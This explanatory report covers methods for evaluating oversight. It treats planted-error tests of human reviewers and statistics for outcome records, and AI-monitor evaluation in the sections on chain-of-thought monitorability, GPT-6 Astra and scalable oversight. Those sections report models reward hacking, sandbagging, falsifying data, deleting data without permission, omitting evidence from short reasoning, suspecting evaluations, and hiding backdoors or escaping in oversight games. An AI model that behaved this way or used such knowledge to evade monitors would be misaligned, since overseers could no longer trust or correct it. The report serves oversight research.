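Time on the task had the clearest link with success. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent faults they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. They were not typing for 62% of the time on faults they caught, compared with 43% on those they missed, so a supervisor who looked for constant activity would have picked out the wrong people. The researchers suggest that people may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases during these pauses.

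Reviewers who found a fault probably took longer partly because they then had to repair it and test the repair. So telling every reviewer to spend 11 minutes per program would not necessarily raise the detection rate. It would still be reasonable to recheck a program that someone approved unusually fast.

This evidence also complicates a suggestion in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 expert seminar. Its proposed measures include how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs, which can be measured directly with planted errors, and how long they take to resolve a problem. Speed is a sensible measure once someone has raised an alarm, but during the review before any alarm, the faster programmers were mostly the ones who had missed something.

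Typing speed, deletions, cursor distance and cursor speed did not distinguish successful reviews from failed ones. Neither did the heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch. The pulse signal from the smart glasses was too noisy to use.

Gaze gave no dependable sign that a particular review was going well. Across the whole group, people moved their eyes less often, and in smaller jumps, on the tasks where they fixed the fault. But this compares different people, who may have different habits. Among the 16 participants who fixed one silent fault and missed the other, the difference in eye movements was no longer reliable, and the difference in how often their gaze settled on a point reversed.

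Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat informative, but mainly when compared with their own ratings on other tasks. The same 16 people rated themselves 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught the fault. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because some people rate all their work highly.

### The difficulty of the planted error

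Each participant faced only two of the six silent faults in the table, and some faults were much easier to catch than others.

| Program | Silent fault | Resolved | Average confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.1 | 8.7 min |
| Attendance | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.1 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first status, not its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.0 | 7.9 min |
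| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.3 | 6.4 min |
| Class tags | Treats capital and small letters as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.8 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.5 | 6.1 min |

An evaluator who planted only the billing fault would have reported a detection rate of 75%, while planting only the timetable fault would have given 8%. These figures are rough, with 12 people per task, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap because the 95% intervals of 43% to 95% and 0.2% to 38% do not overlap (own arithmetic). Dissanayake and colleagues had not seen this difference when they piloted the tasks. The overall rate of 39% depends on this mix of faults, so it would be hard to compare with a rate from any other test.

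Time on task also isn't a useful guide when the tasks differ. People spent longer on the timetable than on billing and did far worse on it. A manager who compared two reviewers by their average times could mistake a difference in the difficulty of their assignments for a difference in the quality of their reviewing.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but these averages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Resolution rates differed more between the easiest and hardest faults than between beginners and advanced programmers, so an evaluator who gave two reviewers different faults could easily mistake a difference in fault difficulty for a difference in skill.

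Dissanayake and colleagues also gave each person two correct programs, but they do not report how often people "repaired" them. Without this false-alarm rate, we cannot calculate d′ or tell whether the better reviewers were more discerning or just more suspicious.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group averaged 85% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73%, even though all the physicians had been trained to use AI.

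Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points, roughly twice the average gap (own arithmetic). The experiment measures how much an error changes the final diagnosis, which is slightly different from whether the physician noticed it. A physician who ignores the advice may reach the right diagnosis, and so protect the patient, without noticing the error.

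### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the benefits clerk catches all of 60 planted errors. If the clerk's true miss rate were *m*, the chance of 60 catches in a row would be (1 − *m*)^60, provided each test was independent. A two-sided 95% interval excludes any miss rate for which that chance is below 2.5%, which gives

*highest miss rate not excluded = 1 − 0.025^(1/60) = 6.0%*

Srivastava gets the same bound from 60 clean trials in an invented example about an AI agent that issues refunds. It doesn't mean that the clerk probably misses 6% of errors, only that a clerk who did would still have a small chance of a perfect score. If the clerk handles 12,500 claims a year and the tool errs on 5% of them, a 6% miss rate would let about 37 errors through each year. (The 29, 299 and 2,995 trials mentioned earlier come from a one-sided bound, which is slightly less strict. For 60 trials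 it would give 4.9%.)

A few misses widen the range considerably (own arithmetic).

| Misses in 60 planted errors | Observed miss rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 6.0% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.04% to 8.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.0% to 13.9% |
| 6 | 10% | 3.8% to 20.5% |

The number of planted errors needed depends on how small a difference the agency wants to detect. Ten were enough to distinguish an overseer who misses 10% of errors from one who misses 50%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between clerks who miss 10% and 20%, the agency would need about 200 planted errors per clerk (own arithmetic). Ranking a whole office of similar clerks this way is probably unrealistic, but a clerk who approves everything is easy to find.

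Sixty planted errors can also provide much less information than the formula implies. If the agency writes ten versions of each of six faults, a clerk who spots one version will tend to spot the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of versions and *r* is the correlation between results on versions of the same fault. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.3, the 60 errors are worth about 16 independent ones, and a perfect score is consistent with a miss rate as high as about 20% (own arithmetic). Because the six programming faults differed so much, planting many kinds of error once or twice seems better than planting a few kinds many times.

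### Overseers who recognise the test

The airport results suggest that screeners who know they are being tested can look better than they are. The coding experiment may have a milder form of this problem. Participants resolved 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. One said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but reviewers who suspect a trap are no longer working as they normally would.

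Lavinda's chatbot pilot includes a step that deliberately raises suspicion. When routinely asked to evaluate the results, the chatbot caught three of five planted faults. It caught the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. An agency that announces an audit is probably measuring how well overseers find errors when they have been alerted, rather than during routine work.

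Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. The TSA told airports to vary the times and days of tests and not to recruit testers from the airport being tested. Its inspection office warned the airport's security director only just before starting, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because word spreads quickly. It also excluded results from officers who had already faced the same item, and set the rules for excluding data in advance so that nobody could drop inconvenient failures later. Evaluators could also ask overseers afterwards which cases they thought were tests, and check whether they did better than guessing.

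Overseers can know that some cases are tests without distorting the measurement, as long as they cannot tell which ones. Their suspicion then applies equally to real cases, and it may even make them more careful.

### Tests that come too often

Planting errors makes errors more common, and people miss a smaller share of errors when they are common. This hardly matters for the benefits clerk, because the tool already makes about 625 mistakes in a year's 12,500 claims, and 60 planted ones add about a tenth. For someone guarding against one hazard a decade, 60 tests a year would mean 600 planted hazards for every real one, and the results would not show how well that person does when hazards are as rare as they normally are.

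One response is to keep testing at the same rate permanently, so that the higher frequency of errors becomes part of the job. The measured detection rate then remains relevant for as long as the tests continue. Good results are not a reason to stop testing, because stopping would remove the conditions that produced them. Projected threat images work this way, and may help keep screeners expecting a threat.

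Some evidence suggests that a reminder wears off quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent fault came before or after the visible one in a round. But that comparison is hard to interpret because half of the "before" tasks were in the second round, after everyone had seen a visible fault in the first.

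### Cost and faults that nobody planted

Srivastava gives human oversight credit only when someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload, but warns that doing so is "costly and can be gamed". The proposal, which nobody has yet validated, also requires evidence on false interventions, speed of escalation and authority to act. A reviewer who spots every planted error but cannot block the action fails. Where the consequences are serious, a team's measurement of its own oversight does not count. The gap between the TSA's local and headquarters results is a good argument for this rule.

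The work required varies a great deal with the setting, and it grows as a test more closely resembles a dangerous situation, because someone has to keep the test safe. Reviewing 60 planted claims a year at ten minutes each would take the benefits clerk ten hours, and someone would also have to write them. A hospital cannot safely give real patients wrong treatment recommendations and hope that a doctor objects, so it would have to use simulated patients or intercept the decision before anyone acted on it.

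Testers can also plant only the errors they think of. GAO found that the TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 attack scenarios involving the faster lanes for pre-approved travellers, but only one of the 30 scenarios that the office testing screeners used the following year involved those lanes. Officials said they relied mainly on professional judgement about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses in familiar procedures, but it will not show how screeners cope with an attack that the office had not thought of.

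Evaluators can reduce this gap by drawing planted errors from risk assessments, past incidents and near misses, and by asking outsiders to write some of them. They can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones got through, a method software engineers call error seeding. Suppose the clerk catches 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75%, and finds 30 real errors over the same period. If the real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones, there were about 40 and the clerk missed about ten. If they are subtler and the clerk catches only 25% of them, there were about 120 and the clerk missed about 90. Rechecking a random sample of approved claims would help show which estimate is closer, and might reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant.

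Even well-chosen errors planted in finished code test only an overseer's final review. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also set limits on the agent before it started, planned the work with it and watched it as it ran. A developer who blocks the agent's access to the payment system may prevent more harm than one who is good at spotting mistakes in payment code, but would get no credit for this in such a test.

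## Testing AI monitors on cases with known answers

If the benefits agency replaced its clerk with a monitor, it could test the monitor much as it tested the clerk, with cases whose correct answers it already knows. A program can work through thousands of cases overnight, so the agency would no longer be limited to 60 planted errors. But many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads this reasoning can find only what the model wrote down. A poor result could therefore come from a weak monitor, or from a model whose written reasoning contains little that any monitor could use.

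Researchers call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The property may be misconduct, such as deception, or something harmless, such as using a hint. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reasoning does not have to be complete to be monitorable. A model may leave the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of a long multiplication, and a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the working.

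### OpenAI's tests and their score

OpenAI built 13 evaluations, which cover 24 test environments. They fall into three groups, according to how the experimenters know the right answer.

In an intervention test, experimenters change one thing in the model's environment, such as by adding a hint, and compare its behaviour with and without the change. The monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer. A process test uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions beforehand, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. An outcome-property test uses a property of the finished work that experimenters can measure reliably, such as whether the model got a high mark on a coding task by cheating (reward hacking). The monitor has to predict this property from the model's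 reasoning or actions.

The score is called g-mean², because it is the square of a geometric mean. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, give the standard form, which they take from OpenAI's work:

*g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)*

A monitor that catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 10% of sound cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25. Because neither rate depends on how common problems are, a monitor does not get a high score just because the model it watches behaves well.

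Unlike d′, g-mean² also depends on the monitor's flagging threshold. If the operator in this example raised the threshold until the monitor caught only 50% of problems, the false-alarm rate would drop to about 1.7% and g-mean² to 0.49, while d′ would stay the same (own arithmetic). A gap in g-mean² between two monitors may therefore partly reflect where their operators set the threshold.

### Scoring a monitor on the cause of an answer

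Intervention tests need a more complicated version of the detection rate, because nobody can see directly which answers the intervention caused. Suppose the agency suspects that its AI tool refuses claims when the file contains a note that a manager expects a refusal. The agency submits the same claim 30 times without the note and 30 times with it. The tool refuses 6 times without the note and 18 times with it, so the note raises the refusal rate from 20% to 60%.

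About 6 of the 18 refusals would probably have happened anyway, which leaves at least 12 that the note caused. If the monitor attributes 9 refusals to the note, the test gives it a detection rate of 9/12, or 75%, rather than 9/18. In general, with the result capped at 100%,

*detection rate = share of outcomes flagged ÷ smallest share that the intervention must have caused*

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the same correction. If the monitor also scores 90% on avoiding false alarms, its g-mean² is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

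The correction can make the monitor look better than it is. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that an intervention caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, and that experimenters can only put bounds on how often that was so. The note might also have led the tool to approve some claims it would otherwise have refused, which would mean it caused more than 12 of the refusals. If it caused all 18, the monitor caught only half of them. The correction would also give full marks to a monitor that flagged 12 refusals, even if the note had not caused 6 of those.

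Chance is also a problem with only 30 runs on each side. OpenAI originally kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to have some effect in the expected direction. But Guan and colleagues note that if an intervention does nothing, about half of the noisy estimates will still be above zero. The monitor then loses marks for failing to find an influence that was never there.

They split the runs, using 60% to choose problems on which the effect is large compared with its margin of error and the other 40% to calculate the score. Using the same runs for both steps would favour problems on which luck had exaggerated the effect. They report no result if fewer than 10% of the problems show a usable effect.

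This correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings. During a long training run, a model's score had seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). After the correction, OpenAI could not report a score from about step 600 onwards because too few problems showed an effect. Guan and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the test was scoring the monitor on ordinary mistakes, and that the model had not become harder to monitor. The rate of misbehaviour had distorted a measure that was supposed to be independent of it.

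### Results before GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Larger monitors usually did better, and monitors that could reason improved when they had more time to reason. Exceptions included very low scores on a test of whether reasoning reveals sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

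Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, could in principle teach it to leave things out of its reasoning. OpenAI followed two large training runs and saw no meaningful decline, but warned that these were only two data points and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

OpenAI also trained a series of models of different sizes and compared them at the same level of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. The finding is useful to an overseer mainly because it shows that the operator can change the monitor's performance without changing the monitor.

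### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra had a lower average score than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, both when the monitor saw only the chain of thought and when it saw everything. With only the chain of thought, the gap narrowed when the reasoning was long. But Astra scored consistently higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and answers.

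Most of the decline came from short chains of thought, some nearly empty, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared on three tests but remained on two others. In one of those two, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the justification in its reasoning appeared independent of that opinion.

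Comparing chains of thought of equal length helps to explain the decline, but in use their length varies. At the same "medium" setting, Astra writes much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. An operator who runs Astra at medium effort has to monitor the short chains of thought, so the relevant gap is the larger one, measured at the same setting.

OpenAI also read some of the transcripts and found that several differences in score had little to do with how much the models revealed. On a test of whether a model asks for confirmation before acting, Astra's higher score for actions alone at medium effort came mainly from two cases in which the monitor had misread Sol. On a coding test, Sol scored lower because the monitor wrongly flagged its honest work as suspicious. On a third test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid the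 leak less well.

The choice of monitor may have mattered too. OpenAI used Sol as the monitor, so Sol read its own reasoning in one half of the comparison and Astra's in the other. Models may follow their own style of reasoning more easily. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated monitor would show whether this gave Sol an advantage.

Lower monitorability also makes it harder to tell whether Astra misbehaves less than Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models in a simulated workspace. Its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But if the monitor were less than half as likely to notice Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's, Astra could have misbehaved as often as Sol, or more often (own arithmetic). A difference that large seems unlikely, because OpenAI's tests suggest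 that many highly destructive actions are obvious even without the chain of thought. Still, Astra's count could be lower partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour.

### The behaviour and the wording of the question

An average score can hide large differences between behaviours. Yan and colleagues trained a small monitor, OwlSight, to look for whatever behaviour its instructions describe. They compared it with eight other models on 15,971 chains of thought and 11 kinds of behaviour. Each monitor answered a specific question, such as whether a particular appeal to authority had moved the model towards answer B, and a general version of it, such as whether the model had given in to outside pressure. The table shows g-mean² for three of the monitors, first on the specific question and then on the general one.

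| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3.8-Flash | OwlSight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.11 / 0.58 | 0.41 / 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| Sabotage | 0.45 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.66 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 0.66 / 0.36 | 0.87 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.83 |

Qwen3.8-Flash is far better than GPT-5.6 Luna at detecting reward hacking when the question is specific, but far worse when it is general. An agency that chose a monitor by its average score might get one that is nearly useless for the behaviour it cares about most, or with the wording it plans to use.

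OwlSight had the highest average on both specific questions (0.70) and general ones (0.67). Qwen3.8-Flash came close on specific questions (0.68) but not on general ones (0.55). OwlSight had the advantage of training on the same 11 categories, while the general-purpose models had only instructions. Some of the answers used for scoring also came from reading the chain of thought. In those cases, the test measures whether a monitor can recognise what is written in the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning reveals what the model did.

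### Judges who know less than the model

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising models that know more than their overseer. Irving and colleagues proposed one method, called debate, in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that a model will avoid lying if its opponent can expose the lie.

To test such a method, the experimenter needs to know the answer while the judge does not. The experimenter can let only the debaters read a text, give only the debaters a calculator, or use a weaker model as the judge. This design imitates a future in which no overseer knows the answer, while still letting the experimenter check the judge's verdict against the correct answer.

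Experiments in 2023 and 2024 compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from one model that argues for a randomly assigned answer. They mostly measured how often the judge was right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure. In their trial, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time. A judge that believed whatever the model said would be right equally often without overseeing anything, because its accuracy would depend on the model's honesty, an outside factor.

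They instead measure how much better an honest model does than a dishonest one. The experimenter tells the model to argue for the true answer, then for the false one, and records how strongly the judge believes it each time:

*agent score difference = log(belief in the honest model) − log(belief in the dishonest model)*

If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0, so training a model to convince that judge would not favor honesty. A negative difference would mean that training favors lying.

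The published results use a different scoring rule, the Brier score, because logarithms become infinite when a probability is 0. The formula then reduces to twice the gap between the two probabilities, or 0.4 in this example (own arithmetic). Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 would give the same result, even though the judge would then doubt the honest model too. The measure shows which behaviour a method rewards, but an evaluator has to check separately whether the judge reaches the right answer.

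In a small trial on 100 school mathematics questions, debate rewarded honesty more than any other method tested. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer without help, apparently because talking with the model made the judge easier to manipulate. Giving debaters more turns made no significant difference. Honesty had a larger advantage when debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging if models keep improving.

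Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used only one judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, and describe the trial as a demonstration. The dishonest models were also told to lie, whereas a model with its own reasons to deceive might do so more skilfully or at different moments. The benchmark is based on the assumption that current models can imitate such deception reasonably well.

### Oversight across a capability gap

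A method that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the model may fail when the gap is wide. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having models of different strengths play games between an overseer and an opponent. They scored the results with Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

*chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))*

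Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance of winning, and a rating 400 points below the opponent's gives about 9%. Each model has separate ratings for playing the overseer and the opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat while the model is too weak to play at all, rise as ability begins to help, and level off once more ability makes no difference.

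The slopes varied between games. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters gained almost nothing, as one might expect when two equally able models argue against each other. This held for three of the four question sets. On the fourth, neither judges nor debaters improved much.

In another game, the opponent tried to hide a harmful function in a program and the overseer tried to spot it. Stronger models won more often as the opponent because they more often wrote hidden functions that worked. Programs with working hidden functions were no more likely to fool the overseer when stronger models wrote them. In the terms of the three-factor model, the hazard rate had risen while the overseer's chance of missing a hazard stayed about the same. The win rate combines both factors, so its rise could be mistaken for better deception.

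Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time (own arithmetic). The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability.

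| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is correct | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden attacker in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for wider gaps, but they are poor forecasts of real oversight. The percentages have different baselines, because a judge guessing between two debaters would be right about half the time, while a villager guessing in Mafia would usually be wrong. In the wargame, another AI model decided whether the escape had succeeded. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like. A more dependable finding is that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task, so an overseer's success at one task is weak evidence about another.

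### What happens when misbehaviour is rare

A monitor that reads each case separately has no memory of earlier cases, so unlike people, it should not become less careful when problems are rare. But the usefulness of a given score still depends on how often the model misbehaves.

Suppose one monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of sound cases, while another catches 99% and wrongly flags 10%. Both have a g-mean² of 0.89. If a model misbehaves in 100 of a million tasks, the first monitor catches about 90 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, while the second catches about 99 and raises about 100,000 (own arithmetic). The people who have to investigate the alarms would not consider the monitors equally good, so an evaluator should publish both rates as well as the g-mean².

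Monitors are also hard to test when misbehaviour is rare. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. At Astra's rate, collecting 100 examples to test a monitor on would take nearly 59,000 runs (own arithmetic). Testing monitors on harmless properties, such as which theorem a model used, avoids this shortage, but OpenAI acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well such tests predict a monitor's performance on real misconduct.

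### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently or write different reasoning, so its score may not apply to ordinary use. According to the system card, Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of its samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, against 28% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 51% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being evaluated and there was so little time for testing.

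These figures count only suspicions that the model wrote down. They also come from tests of behaviour rather than of monitors. Suspecting a test could raise or lower a monitor's score, because a model might explain itself more fully when it expects a reader, or leave more out. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI removed the cases in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This gives some support to the comparison, but removing those cases cannot correct for unexpressed suspicions.

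### Why a score may not carry over to the next model

A monitor's score depends on both the monitor and the model it watches. OpenAI used the same monitor and tests for Sol and Astra, yet the scores were lower for Astra. An operator who had approved the monitor based on its results with Sol would have overestimated how well it could read Astra's reasoning.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Training normally rewards a model for solving the task, so its chain of thought takes whatever form helps with that. A monitor uses the same text for a different purpose, and succeeds only if the text happens to contain the relevant information in a form it can use. A new training run can therefore make the reasoning less informative without anyone intending it. Astra can also do many more tasks than earlier models without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor with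 less to read.

Changes in model design may also matter. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. Several safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque to people, though they did not think it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. If reasoning did become that opaque, a monitor that reads the chain of thought would be of little use, however well it had scored on earlier models.

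More encouragingly, Yan and colleagues report that OwlSight also works on reasoning from models not included in its training. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of OpenAI's tests on 12 models and compared the scores with how well each model could follow instructions about its own reasoning. The relationship varied with the instruction and the test, so this ability does not seem to predict monitorability reliably.

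Operators therefore have to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, at the reasoning settings they use. OpenAI has made this easier by releasing most of its test data and the code for the score. It says it will keep publishing results for new reasoning models as long as it relies on chains of thought for safety. If an operator replaces the monitor at the same time as the model, it should also run the old monitor on the new model. Otherwise, a better monitor could hide that the model has become harder to read.

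## Outcome records corrected for outside factors

The outcome record is worth using even though luck affects it, because it includes hazards that nobody thought to plant in a test. Economists, hospital statisticians and nuclear regulators have developed ways to correct such records for some of the effects of luck.

### The informativeness principle

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer who has to decide how to pay a worker and can see the result of the work but not the effort that went into it. The result depends on both effort and luck. Holmstrom concludes that the employer should also use another signal, such as a supervisor's impression, if and only if it provides information about the worker's conduct beyond what the result provides. This is now known as the informativeness principle.

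Suppose *x* is the result, *y* the signal and *a* the person's conduct. The signal adds nothing if the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together splits into two factors:

*f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)*

Conduct appears only in the second factor, which does not contain the signal. So once the employer knows the result, any given signal is as likely if the person worked hard as if they did not. If the probability cannot be split in this way, the signal is informative.

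One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine can also stop because a component outside his control fails. If the employer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control than when it was in a component he maintains. In a more extreme example, a natural disaster destroys a crop. The size of the harvest then carries no information about the farm workers' effort, so the employer should not hold them responsible for the loss.

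The employer can save money by checking the signal only after a bad result or at random, and both methods remain informative. The benefits agency could read the clerk's files whenever an applicant complains, or read a random 2% of them. Reading only after complaints would be cheaper per error found, but it would miss a clerk whose careless decisions happened to harm nobody.

Holmstrom proves that even a very noisy signal has some value if it is informative and costs nothing to collect and use, but he doesn't show how much. His proof also assumes that the employer can write any contract, however complicated. If only simple rules are practical, such as a fixed bonus, an informative signal may not improve them. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that economists regard the principle as perhaps the most robust result in this field and it has influenced work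 on executive pay, insurance and regulation. An evaluator who is judging an overseer, rather than setting their pay, needs only the statistical part of the principle, which is a condition on what one can infer from the evidence.

### Comparison with peers

The principle explains why it helps to compare people who face the same shocks. Suppose two benefits offices use the same AI tool. Wrongful refusals at each office depend on its clerk, local luck, and shocks that affect both offices, such as a faulty update to the tool. The second office's record helps in judging the first clerk, even though it doesn't depend on that clerk's conduct, because it provides information about the shared shocks. If wrongful refusals double at both offices in March, the update is the likely cause, but if they double at only one, its clerk becomes a more plausible explanation.

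How much this helps depends on how much of their luck the two offices share. The table shows how much variance due to luck remains in the first clerk's score, as a percentage of the variance in that clerk's own record (own arithmetic). It assumes that both offices are equally exposed to luck and that the second clerk's conduct has not changed.

| Share of the luck that both offices have in common | Clerk's own record | Record minus the other office's | Record with the best weight on the other office |
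|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 200% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 140% | 91% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 80% | 100% | 40% | 36% |

When less than half of the luck is shared, subtracting the other office's full record adds more luck to the clerk's record than it removes, because the other office has local luck of its own. The best weight here equals the shared fraction, so if 30% of the luck is shared, the evaluator should subtract only 30% of the amount by which the other office's record differed from its usual level. Subtracting the average of many offices works better because their local luck tends to cancel out. In the same 30% case, it leaves 70% of the variance.

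Comparison with peers also hides failings that the peers share. If every clerk trusts the tool too much, each will look average. The method can rank clerks within the agency, but it cannot show that any of them is good enough.

### Observed and expected deaths

Hospitals are the best-known place where evaluators compare outcomes in this way. A statistician uses records from many hospitals to estimate how a patient's chance of dying depends on age, diagnosis and other illnesses. Adding up these chances for one hospital's patients gives its expected deaths, meaning the number an average hospital would have had with the same patients. The usual measure is

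*mortality ratio = observed deaths / expected deaths*

A hospital with 12 deaths against 8 expected has a ratio of 1.5. If deaths occur independently, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.6, so the hospital's underlying death rate could be anywhere from about 20% below average to more than twice the average. Among 100 average hospitals with 8 expected deaths each, about 11 would have 12 or more by chance. A ratio of 1.5 would be clearly above average only if it came from at least about 30 deaths against 20 expected (own arithmetic).

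More data would narrow the interval, but it would not correct a bad estimate of expected deaths. Lilford, Mohammed and colleagues (2004), in *Use and misuse of process and outcome data in managing performance*, warn that people often overinterpret comparisons of death rates by treating them as judgements about the quality of care. Managers may then impose what Lilford and colleagues call "capricious sanctions", such as poor star ratings, or give hospitals rewards they have not earned.

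Adjusting for differences between patients can create a false gap between hospitals. Suppose that 6% of emergency patients and 2% of planned patients die nationally. Two hospitals each treat 1,000 equally ill patients equally well, and 40 die at each. The first admits half of its patients as emergencies, so its expected deaths are 40 and its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.0. The second admits three quarters of its patients as emergencies, because local doctors have no other way to refer them, so its expected deaths are 50 and its ratio is 0.8. The unadjusted death rates are equal, as they should be, but the adjustment makes the second hospital look 20% better.

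Record-keeping can have a similar effect. A hospital that records more of its patients' existing illnesses raises its expected number of deaths without treating anyone differently. If staff record a complication caused by poor care as an illness the patient arrived with, the adjustment wrongly attributes the hospital's own mistake to the patient's condition on arrival.

Srivastava and Sah recommend a calculation that shows how easily an unrecorded factor could explain a gap. For a risk ratio *RR*, the factor would have to raise both the exposure and the chance of harm by at least

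*RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))*

For a ratio of 1.5 this is about 2.4. An unrecorded kind of frailty could account for the whole excess if frail patients were at least 2.4 times as common at this hospital as elsewhere and at least 2.4 times as likely to die as other patients. Doctors would have to judge whether that is plausible, but the formula gives them specific figures to debate. It doesn't account for chance, which could explain the excess by itself when there are only 12 deaths.

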